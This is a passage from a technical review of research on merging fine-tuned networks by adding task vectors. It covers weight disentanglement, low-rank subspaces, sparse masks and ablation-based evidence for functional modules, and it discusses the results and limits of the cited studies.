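The accuracy results are harder to interpret. In the table, "Probe" is the accuracy with new output layers on the unchanged pre-trained network. The last column is addition's gain over the probe divided by the separate specialists' gain over the probe.

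| Pre-training | Probe (%) | Specialists (%) | After addition (%) | Best coefficient | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/16** | | | | | |
| Supervised, 1 million images | 72.1 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Supervised, 14 million images | 80.7 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 0.05 | 9 |
| MAE, 1 million images | 62.8 | 84.5 | 63.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| DINO, 1 million images | 82.2 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 0 | 0 |
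| CLIP, 400 million images | 86.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 0.10 | 53 |
| CLIP, 2 billion images | 86.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 0.15 | 55 |
| **Larger networks** | | | | | |
| Supervised, 14 million images | 80.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 0.05 | 26 |
| CLIP, 2 billion images | 90.8 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 0.15 | 36 |

Normalised accuracy runs from 73.0% to 96.7%, but the probe alone comes within four points of every result, so these figures are not strong evidence that the task vectors combine well. DINO gains nothing from addition and MAE almost nothing, although both have a region of low error. The maps show that small edits do these networks little harm, but no coefficient makes the sum of eight edits very useful. Only CLIP's ViT-B/16 keeps about half of the possible gain.

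Hazimeh and colleagues take the small coefficients to mean that addition barely changes the network. That is plausible, but the size of the change also depends on the length of the vector that the coefficient multiplies. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each network, over a range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$, so the vectors may differ greatly in length. A coefficient of 0.05 could then be a larger step in one network than 0.15 in another. The same problem affects comparisons between the heatmaps, whose axes are also coefficients.

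The results are weak evidence about the value of captions, because CLIP trained on hundreds of times more images than the DINO and MAE networks. More data doesn't clearly help. Going from 400 million to 2 billion images left CLIP's results almost unchanged. For the supervised ViT-B/16, pre-training on 14 times as many images raised accuracy after addition by 7.9 points, but it raised probe accuracy by 8.6 points, so the task vectors contributed less. The evidence that network size helps is stronger. The two networks with supervised pre-training on 14 million images have almost the same probe accuracy, but addition gains 3.1 points in the larger one and 1.0 in the smaller.

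Hazimeh and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which trains the network and a random output layer together without probing first. The specialists remained good, but their vectors combined much less well:

| Pre-training of ViT-B/16 | Specialists (%) | After addition (%) | Normalised (%) | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1 million images | 87.9 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 0.35 |
| Supervised, 14 million images | 90.2 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 0.25 |
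| MAE | 82.1 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 0.25 |
| DINO | 87.9 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, 2 billion images | 92.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 0.30 |

Here the best coefficients are well above zero, so the vectors contribute something in every network. Pre-training without captions evidently helps, since the supervised ViT-B/16 pre-trained on 1 million images reaches 44.5%, compared with 4.5% for the same architecture starting from random weights. The two networks had different output layers, but the difference is still large.

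However, supervised pre-training on 14 million images now ranks ahead of CLIP. The same CLIP weights reach a normalised accuracy of 75.9% under full fine-tuning if the output layer is initialised from the text encoder instead of randomly. Pre-training is therefore not sufficient by itself, and how fine-tuning begins matters a lot. One likely reason is that a random output layer produces misleading gradients at first, which push the network away from useful features.

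Even under full fine-tuning, the heatmaps for pairs of tasks showed strong disentanglement. In most of the networks, adding task vectors worked well for two or three tasks but got worse as more were added. The main evidence that pre-training in general produces disentanglement comes from pairs of tasks, so it does not show that pre-training makes large sums of task vectors work.

Results from forgetting studies also conflict with the heatmaps on which kind of pre-training is best. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises experiments by Cossu and colleagues in which pre-training without labels protected against forgetting while supervision hurt performance. In the heatmaps, supervised networks did better than MAE and DINO.

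### During pre-training

No study seems to have measured disentanglement error at successive checkpoints (saved weights) of a pre-training run. Comparing random weights with a finished network shows only that something changed in between. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. and Hazimeh et al. left the question to future work, as did *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a later thesis that repeats the random-weights experiment.

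The closest experiment comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They studied whether averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks also averages their activations $f^{(\ell)}$ at each layer $\ell$:

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

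They call this cross-task linearity. To see where it comes from, they pre-trained a small convolutional network on some classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, for between 0 and 20 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned copies on other classes for 10 passes. The two sides of the equation agreed more closely after longer pre-training. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less. Mixing pre-training images into the fine-tuning data improved the agreement.

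Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement, but it gives only half of what is needed. Suppose it holds exactly at the output for $\theta_0$, $\theta_0 + 2\tau_1$ and $\theta_0 + 2\tau_2$. Taking the midpoint of each pair gives

$$f(\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) = \tfrac12 f(\theta_0+2\tau_1) + \tfrac12 f(\theta_0+2\tau_2), \qquad f(\theta_0+\tau_i) = \tfrac12 f(\theta_0) + \tfrac12 f(\theta_0+2\tau_i)$$

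Combining these gives $f_{12} = f_1 + f_2 - f_0$ in the earlier notation, so the interaction is zero. The leakage, $f_2 - f_0$ on task 1's inputs, can still take any value. Zhou and colleagues' decomposition also allows leakage, because its parts do not vanish outside their tasks' supports. Their experiment is good evidence that interaction falls during pre-training, at least in one small network, but it doesn't show that leakage falls.

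Distance remains a possible explanation here as well. Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from higher-order terms, the departure from linearity at the output is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}}{2}\, \lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the output curves around the starting weights. Pre-training could reduce this bound by making the network flatter or by keeping the fine-tuned networks closer together. At the same curvature, the fourfold difference in distance that Neyshabur and colleagues found on photographs would raise the bound sixteenfold. A checkpoint study of disentanglement would therefore need to record the lengths of the task vectors, and measure leakage and interaction separately.

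Disentanglement may not grow steadily during pre-training. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks from successive ImageNet checkpoints and found that accuracy on quick drawings stopped improving after about 10 passes through ImageNet, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept rising until about 60. They suggest that at some point during pre-training, the network enters the low-loss region that it later shares with its fine-tuned versions. If task addition depends on being in that region, disentanglement could appear fairly suddenly.

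Engineers also merge checkpoints from a single pre-training run, which speeds up training and can improve the final model. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reviews this practice. Merging them does not test disentanglement, because the checkpoints are stages of training on the same data.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) followed a kind of separation through training, but in activations rather than weights. They trained small transformers from scratch on language-like sequences, such as the rolls of biased dice. Each sequence came from a hidden task, such as one particular die, which the network had to infer from the rolls so far. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks supplied the rest.

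Yan and colleagues define a "task vector" as the network's average activation on one task minus its average over all tasks, not as a difference between weights. These vectors sum to zero by construction, so the three common tasks' vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another. Yan and colleagues instead report near-orthogonality between the subspace of the common tasks and the activations on tasks the network has never seen. The two overlap heavily early in training, and the overlap then shrinks towards chance level only when the training data contain many rare tasks.

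This separation affects what the network can do. On sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, removing the common-task subspace from the activations destroyed all the benefit of context on common tasks but only 13% of it on new ones. Removing a second subspace, which Yan and colleagues had fitted on rare tasks, destroyed 2% of the benefit on common tasks and nearly 100% on new ones. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the result concerns how a network represents tasks and not how it responds to changes in its weights. It suggests that the variety of tasks in the training data may matter more than the amount of training. Researchers could test whether this also holds for weight changes by varying the number of tasks in pre-training.

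## Task-specific subspaces and sparse masks in fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning changes nearly all of the pre-trained weights, yet a small part of a task vector is often enough to perform its task. Some researchers have shown this by keeping only a few directions in each layer's weight change, and others by keeping only the changes to some individual weights. The part that is enough for one task may still interfere with another, so these results don't establish disentanglement, although they can suggest that each task uses its own part of the network.

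### Splitting a weight change into directions

A layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix. If fine-tuning changes that matrix by $\Delta$, it adds $\Delta h$ to the layer's output. Singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of components:

$$\Delta = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's input and each $u_j$ is a direction in its output. The $v_j$ are orthonormal, and so are the $u_j$. The singular values $\sigma_j$ are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. Component $j$ adds $\sigma_j (v_j^\top h)\, u_j$ to the output, so it contributes nothing when the input $h$ is orthogonal to $v_j$.

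A 2×2 change for an invented task A has two components:

$$\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = 0.9 \cdot \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ point along $(1, 1)$ in the first component and along $(1, -1)$ in the second. $\Delta_A$ changes the output by $(0.9, 0.9)$ for the input $(1, 1)$, but by only $(0.1, -0.1)$ for $(1, -1)$. Dropping the second component leaves a matrix with 0.45 in every entry, which is the closest single-component matrix to $\Delta_A$ in squared error.

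A task occupies a low-dimensional subspace of a layer if a few components reproduce nearly all of its effect. Such a task can still change every weight, as in the shortened matrix, where all four entries are non-zero.

### How few directions are enough

*Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the weight changes of CLIP models fine-tuned on up to 20 image datasets. On ViT-B/32, the 20 fine-tuned models averaged 91.4% accuracy. Keeping only the largest 3% of components in each layer (23 of 768 in a typical attention matrix) lowered the average by 1.5 points.

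They then kept a share of $1/T$ of the components for each of $T$ tasks:

| Model | Tasks | Components kept (%) | Full specialists (%) | Shortened specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 12.5 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 5 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 12.5 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 5 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

This is strong evidence that a few directions are enough for image classification with CLIP. *Model Merging* connects the finding to its account of task vectors as approximate gradients, because the gradients of deep networks are often close to low-rank, meaning a few components make up most of each gradient. But each shortened specialist contains only one task's update, so the accuracies in the table don't show how the updates behave when combined.

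### Singular task interference

Gargiulo and colleagues measure the overlap between tasks with a score called singular task interference (STI). For one layer, they place the output directions of all the tasks side by side in a matrix $U$, do the same for the input directions in $V$, and put the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The score is

$$\text{STI} = \big\lVert (U^\top U - I)\, \Sigma\, (V^\top V - I) \big\rVert_1$$

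where the norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries. $U^\top U$ contains the cosine between every pair of output directions. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes each direction's cosine with itself, and directions within one task are already orthogonal, so only overlaps between different tasks remain.

For two tasks with one component each, the formula reduces to $|c_u c_v|(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$, where $c_u$ is the cosine between the two output directions and $c_v$ is the cosine between the two input directions. As an example, suppose task A's update is the main component of $\Delta_A$, and task B's update has a singular value of 0.6 with both directions along $(1, 0)$. Both cosines are 0.71, so the score is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. For a unit input along $(1, 1)$, task A's component changes the output by 0.9 and task B's by 0.42. Task B's update therefore substantially changes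 the output for task A's input, even though one direction is enough for each task.

The score can also miss leakage. If the two updates have the same input direction but orthogonal output directions, then $c_u = 0$ and the score is zero, even though task B's update acts at full strength on task A's inputs. Whether this changes the final output depends on the later layers. Like the cosine between task vectors, the score does not account for which activations reach the layer.

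Overlap is not always harmful. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* (2025) notes that overlapping components can reinforce or oppose each other. STI does not distinguish the two cases because it adds up absolute values.

Other measures based only on weights have similar problems. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) takes the squared distance between the merged update and each task's own update, divides it by the squared length of that task's update, and averages the results over tasks. Adding eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length gives a score of 7, even if the network is perfectly disentangled, while the unedited model scores 1.

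In a ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, STI was highest in the first transformer layers and much lower in the deeper ones. Gargiulo and colleagues attribute this to early layers handling features that all the tasks share. This explanation is plausible, but STI also grows with the singular values, so larger updates in the early layers would produce the same pattern.

### Making the directions orthogonal

To reduce the overlap, Gargiulo and colleagues keep $1/T$ of each task's components and replace $U$ and $V$ with the nearest matrices whose columns are all orthogonal. They then rebuild the merged layer from these new directions and the original singular values. The table shows normalised accuracy on ViT-B/32 with each step on its own and with both together:

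| Components kept per task | Directions made orthogonal | 8 tasks (%) | 14 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| $1/T$ | No | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| All | Yes | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| $1/T$ | Yes | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

The second row is the most informative for disentanglement. With eight tasks, the experiment discarded seven-eighths of each task's directions, and the sum of the truncated updates worked slightly worse than the sum of the full ones. The small subspaces that are sufficient for the separate tasks therefore interfere about as much as the full updates. The experiments in *AdaRank* suggest that this happens because truncation keeps the largest components, which interact most across tasks but also tend to help their own task most.

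In the last row, shortening each update to 96 directions matters because eight sets of that size fit exactly in a layer with 768 dimensions. Eight full sets of 768 orthogonal directions do not fit, so forcing them to be orthogonal distorts them badly. The high accuracy shows that the tasks can be moved into separate subspaces with little loss, which is useful for merging, but ordinary fine-tuning had not put them there.

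### Recognising a task from its input directions

The input directions do contain information about which task an image belongs to. *Model Merging* uses them to choose task vectors for each image without knowing its dataset. The method passes the image through a merged model and takes the activations $h$ at one layer. It then computes how much of $h$ lies outside each task's input subspace:

$$r_i = \lVert h - V_i V_i^\top h \rVert$$

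It adds the updates of the tasks with the smallest $r_i$ to the pre-trained weights and classifies the image with the resulting weights. On ViT-L/14 with 20 datasets, this reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for specialists. The best layer for recognising the task varied a lot between datasets, and recognition accuracy differed by up to 40 points across layers.

The directions also have some recognisable meaning in the middle and later layers. When a method was used to match them to text descriptions, the main directions for Cars matched "image of a car" and those for the texture dataset DTD matched "close-up of a textured mesh". In early layers, the matches were irrelevant, such as a penguin for DTD.

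However, recognising a task only requires its own subspace to fit the activations better than the others do, which is a weaker condition than disentanglement, where the other tasks' updates must have almost no effect. Similar tasks can fail to meet even the weaker condition. MNIST and EMNIST, a larger handwriting dataset, share many input directions. Together they can fit images from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, better than KMNIST's own subspace does, because all three datasets contain white shapes on a black background. The method therefore leaves out task vectors too similar to ones it has already included.

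### Parallel and orthogonal changes to a neuron

Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron*, split the weight change in a different way, one neuron at a time. A neuron computes one activation from a list of incoming weights $w_0$. Its change $\tau$ has a part parallel to $w_0$ and a part orthogonal to it:

$$\tau_\parallel = \frac{w_0^\top \tau}{\lVert w_0 \rVert^2}\, w_0, \qquad \tau_\perp = \tau - \tau_\parallel$$

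The parallel part makes the neuron more or less sensitive to the pattern it already detects, while the orthogonal part makes it respond to something else in the input.

On seven language tasks, fine-tuned T5-large models averaged 88.0%, compared with 53.1% for the pre-trained model. Keeping only the orthogonal parts of the changes from fine-tuning also gave 88.0%, while keeping only the parallel parts gave 52.7%. Rescaling existing responses evidently contributed very little to what these models learned in fine-tuning.

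This is weak evidence for a small task subspace. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs, the parallel part has one dimension and the orthogonal part has 1,023, so a random change would also lie almost entirely in the orthogonal part.

The split does not separate tasks from one another either. In the three-weight toy network, the neuron's incoming weights are $(0.5, -1.0)$, and the two tasks change them by $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$. These changes are orthogonal, but the parts of them orthogonal to the pre-trained weights are $(0.32, 0.16)$ and $(0.24, 0.12)$, which point in the same direction. With only two inputs, the orthogonal parts must lie on the same line, and with 1,024 inputs they still can. Fang and colleagues' merged T5-large averaged 82.2%, about six points below the specialists, so interference remained.

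### Grouping tasks by their subspaces

If subspaces predict which tasks combine well, engineers could use them to decide which task vectors to merge. Wu and Pan (2026), in *GRAM*, tested this by dividing tasks into groups and building one merged model per group. They compare the output subspaces of two tasks, each with $r$ directions, using the squared distance

$$d^2 = r - \lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{s=1}^{r} \sin^2\theta_s$$

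The principal angles $\theta_s$ describe how far one subspace tilts away from the other. The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and $r$ for orthogonal ones. Wu and Pan average this distance over layers and group tasks that have small distances between them.

Their main language experiment used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with Flan-T5-base:

| Grouping | Average score |
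|---|---|
| One merged model for all eight tasks | 81.9 |
| Two models, random groups of four | 82.4 |
| Two models, another clustering rule applied to the subspaces | 82.9 |
| Two models, Wu and Pan's grouping | 83.8 |
| Eight separate specialists | 84.6 |

The subspaces seem to provide useful information, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Wu and Pan's grouping has six tasks in one model and two in the other, while the random groups have four each. The pair might do well mainly because so few tasks share its model. Each result also comes from a single run.

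For the eight image datasets on ViT-B/32, the subspace geometry mattered less, and most of the benefit came from having a second model. Going from two models to one lowered performance by 3.4 points, while replacing the subspace distance with a measure that ignores how tasks relate lowered it by only 0.5.

Wu and Pan group tasks whose subspaces overlap, whereas Gargiulo and colleagues treat overlap as interference. They differ because Wu and Pan allow each merged update a fixed number of directions, which similar tasks can share but dissimilar tasks must divide between them. Wu and Pan's distance therefore measures how much of an update the merge must discard, and two tasks can be close by this measure but still interfere with each other's outputs.

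Subspace methods also work better on some kinds of model than on others. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) merges a subspace common to all tasks with task-specific ones. In Wu and Pan's reruns, it reached 85.8% on ViT-B/32, slightly above the 85.0% for Gargiulo and colleagues' method. On the GLUE tasks, it scored 76.4, below the 78.2 for simple weight averaging.

### Masks on the merged weights

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, looked for tasks among individual weights instead of directions. They add all the task vectors to get a merged vector $\tau_{\text{sum}}$. For each task, they then choose a mask $m_t$, a list of zeros and ones that marks which entries of the merged vector to keep:

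$$m_t = 1 \;\text{ where }\; |\tau_t| \ge \lambda_t\, |\tau_{\text{sum}} - \tau_t|, \qquad m_t = 0 \;\text{ elsewhere}$$

An entry survives if the task's own change is large enough compared with the total change from the other tasks. With $\lambda_t = 1$, the mask brings the kept entries as close as possible to the original task vector, measured by the sum of absolute differences. In the toy network it works like this:

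| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector $\tau_A$ | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector $\tau_B$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged vector | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Merged vector with A's mask | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Merged vector with B's mask | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The masks recovered nearly all of the specialists' accuracy:

| Model | Tasks | Specialists (%) | Plain addition (%) | Merged vector with masks (%) |
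|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 92.8 | 70.8 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 91.3 | 60.6 | 90.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 94.7 | 74.0 | 93.7 |
| T5-large | 11 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 76.5 |

Simpler masks that kept the largest 10% of entries for each task reached only 75.3% on ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, so the choice of weights matters.

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information for each task, and that tasks mostly use non-overlapping sets of weights. The first conclusion is only partly justified, because the masks also contain information. A mask for ViT-B/32 has a binary entry for each of about 86 million weights, computed using the specialist's own task vector. With $\lambda_t = 1$, it keeps only entries where the merged vector has the same sign as the specialist's. A useful control would add random noise to one task vector in place of the other tasks' vectors. If a mask still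 recovered the accuracy, the recovery would be weak evidence about how real tasks share a network.

Wang and colleagues chose $\lambda_t$ for each task by accuracy on held-out data, but this search with task data is less of a concern because they tried only five values, from 0.2 to 0.6.

These values affect how many weights survive. If eight task vectors consisted of unrelated random numbers with the same bell-shaped distribution, the rule would keep about 69% of the weights for each task at $\lambda_t = 0.2$ and 36% at 0.6. For 20 tasks, the shares would be 54% and 23%. Real task vectors have less even entries, so their shares can differ. Still, a mask that keeps a third of the weights would not by itself be evidence that a task is localised. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) finds much smaller parts, "tiny regions" that hold the skills learned in fine-tuning, and reports compressing a model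 to 1% of its original size without losing performance.

### What overlapping masks mean for merging

Wang and colleagues also counted how many masks include each weight. They call a weight "catastrophic" if no mask includes it, "selfish" if exactly one does, and "general" if at least two do. All three kinds occurred in noticeable numbers, so the masks partly overlap.

Deleting weight changes from the merged vector according to these counts gave higher accuracy than plain addition. For 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, deleting the catastrophic changes raised accuracy from 60.6% to 64.5%, and deleting the selfish ones as well raised it to 65.4%. On ViT-L/14, the same deletions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.7% and then to 78.9%.

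The improvement from deleting selfish changes is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tasks are separate. If a selfish change affected only its own task, deleting it could not help any other. Deleting these changes improved the average because they disturbed the other tasks more than they helped their own. The effect depends on how the vectors were merged, and with TIES, deleting the selfish changes lowered accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 64.5% to 63.2%.

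### Separate weights without separate behaviour

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether separate weights produce separate behaviour. They randomly divided CLIP's weights into eight equal sets and let each task change only one set. The task vectors had no weights in common, so they were exactly orthogonal and each task had a perfect mask.

| Fine-tuning | Specialists (%) | After addition (%) | Normalised (%) |
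|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| Each task changes its own eighth of the weights | 89.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |

Completely separating the weights did not reduce interference. As in the toy network, changes to different weights can still contribute to the same sum. The random sets were scattered throughout the network, and giving each task whole neurons or layers might work better. Still, the experiment shows that tasks with non-overlapping masks aren't necessarily disentangled.

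The weights that suffice for a task need not be special to it. Wang and colleagues assigned sets of weights to tasks at random, yet the tasks came within about three points of ordinary fine-tuning on average. Most tasks could presumably have used one of the other sets almost as well. Truncated updates from singular value decomposition also support this, because they change nearly every weight while a sparse mask changes few, yet both can preserve a task.

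If a network still performs a task when only 3% of the directions are kept, those directions are sufficient for the task. Deleting them may not remove the capability, however, because the other 97% could be enough to perform it. To show that a capability depends on a particular part of the network, an experiment has to remove that part and check that the capability disappears while other capabilities survive.

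## Functional modules found by ablation inside trained networks

Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see which functions fail. Researchers have used it on trained networks to look for functional modules, which are parts whose removal impairs one function but not others. If training produces such modules, engineers might be able to edit one without disturbing the rest.

### Double dissociation

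The standard evidence for a module is the double dissociation, which comes from research on brain injuries. Damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part impairs B and spares A. Either half alone is much weaker evidence. If an injury impairs arithmetic but not spelling, arithmetic may simply be more fragile, and any injury of that size might have had the same effect. A second injury that impairs spelling but not arithmetic rules out this explanation.

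Selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond more to one function than to another, is easier to measure but does not show that the network needs the neuron. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten small recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time, to judge motion or colour depending on a cue. One direction in the activations predicted the motion signal and another the colour signal, each explaining over three-quarters of the variance. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

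They score a double dissociation with an index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\Big)$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the intended drop in accuracy when the experimenter removes a function's own part, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the collateral drop on the other function. The intact motion and colour networks were 87.2% accurate on both judgements. Removing a larger motion subspace, with several directions, left accuracy at 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace left it at 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The smaller intended drop is 0.314 and the larger collateral drop is 0.036, so the index is about 0.28. Its nominal maximum is 1, but guessing gives 50% on these two-way choices, so the index could not go much above 0.37.

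### Modules as neurons, rotated subspaces and linear subspaces

Saha and colleagues argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialised. They look for a matrix $Q$ that splits the list of activations $h$ into three blocks, one for each function and a residual for everything else:

$$Qh = [z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}]$$

To ablate a function, they set its block to zero and convert back to ordinary activations with $Q^{-1}$. They define three levels of modularity by the matrices they allow, and each level includes the one before. A network with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, illustrates all three:

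| Level | Allowed $Q$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | Reorderings of the neurons | A uses $h_1$, B uses $h_2$ |
| Rotated subspaces | Rotations | A uses $h_1 + h_2$, B uses $h_1 - h_2$ |
| Linear subspaces | Invertible matrices with a bounded condition number | A uses $h_1$, B uses $h_1 + h_2$ |

In the rotated example, deleting either neuron damages both functions, although the two functions are independent. In the linear example, the directions that A and B use meet at 45°, so no rotation separates them completely. A linear map can still remove A by setting $h_1$ to zero and adjusting $h_2$ so that the sum stays the same. This is more elaborate than deleting a part, because it also changes $h_2$ to preserve B.

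A linear map's condition number is the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. Without a limit on this number, a linear map could separate any two functions that use different directions, however close those directions are. With two neurons, separating directions 45° apart takes a condition number of 2.4, while separating directions 1° apart takes about 115.

### Dissociations in recurrent networks

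The main test used recurrent networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. In the Anti task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks share no required computation.

The networks used one of two activation functions, softplus, a smooth version of the cut-off at zero, or tanh, which squeezes values to between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had concluded from this difference in 2019 that tanh networks lack modules. The ablation scores suggest otherwise:

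| Activation function | Neurons | After rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to assign whole neurons to the two tasks raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so the modules in these networks seem to exist only as subspaces. Rotation is not always enough to find them. In the motion and colour networks, which also use tanh, only a linear map scored well above zero.

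The linear scores in the table are somewhat optimistic because they match the best results across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried. During fitting, the researchers also kept whichever version of the map did best on a stand-in for the dissociation score. The softplus score is slightly lower for the linear map than for rotation, even though every rotation is an allowed linear map, so the fitting evidently did not always find the best solution.

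### Could the fitted map create the separation?

A flexible map trained to separate two tasks might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. To check this, Saha and colleagues compared each fitted map for the motion and colour networks with 100 random maps that stretch the activations by the same amounts. The fitted maps averaged 0.261, the random maps 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers 0.010. Flexibility alone is therefore not enough to produce the fitted maps' scores, but both controls are weak because neither tests the fitting procedure on two real tasks that share their computation.

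Pairs of overlapping tasks provide a better control. One pair consisted of DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, and another consisted of DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore a second source of input. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored at most 0.052 on these pairs in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is good evidence that the separation of Anti from DM1 reflects something about the network.

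However, the separated subspaces do not contain everything needed for their tasks. Removing the residual from the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy on both judgements to about 72%. An edit confined to one subspace might not affect the other task, but an edit that changed the residual would probably affect both.

### Separate information in vision and language models

The same paper's abstract also describes the vision and language results as dissociations under ablation, but these experiments measured nearest neighbours instead. Saha and colleagues repainted photographs in many artistic styles, so that every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They then fitted subspaces for content and style to the activations of existing image networks.

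In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours included 16 times as many images in the same style in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 for rotations and 1.1 for reordered neurons. The results for content were similar but weaker, with ratios of 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Language models with up to 1.5 billion weights showed a comparable separation between syntax and meaning. The separation disappeared when the experimenters shuffled the content and style labels.

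These results show that the two kinds of information can be read out separately, but not that the network uses them separately. The motion and colour directions are a reason for caution, because they predicted well but removing them had no effect. Saha and colleagues propose the missing test, which is to remove the content subspace and check whether the network can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

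### Removing neurons from language models

Larger language models show dissociations even at the level of neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer with respect to that activation.

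They then replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task with their values from the other prompt, and tested the model on the remaining tasks. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were these:

| Neurons important for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
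| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, ablating a domain's neurons harmed performance more within that domain than in the others, which is a double dissociation. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. Performance on social tasks fell only slightly, so removing a task's most important neurons need not remove the whole skill. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports finer divisions within language, with separate circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency.

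Some categories that people recognise lack neurons of their own. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) zeroed the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on one domain, and measured the damage beyond that caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons cut the typical probability of the correct next token in Chinese text by a factor of about 5,300 and barely affected English. Zeroing an academic subject's neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage on that subject's questions as on other subjects' questions, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time.

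Armstrong and colleagues argue that modules form where the training data use different tokens, as Chinese and English do but biology and physics mostly don't. Another possible explanation is that they ranked neurons by activity, rather than by effect on the answer as Han and colleagues did, and so may have missed neurons that matter for a subject without being especially active on it.

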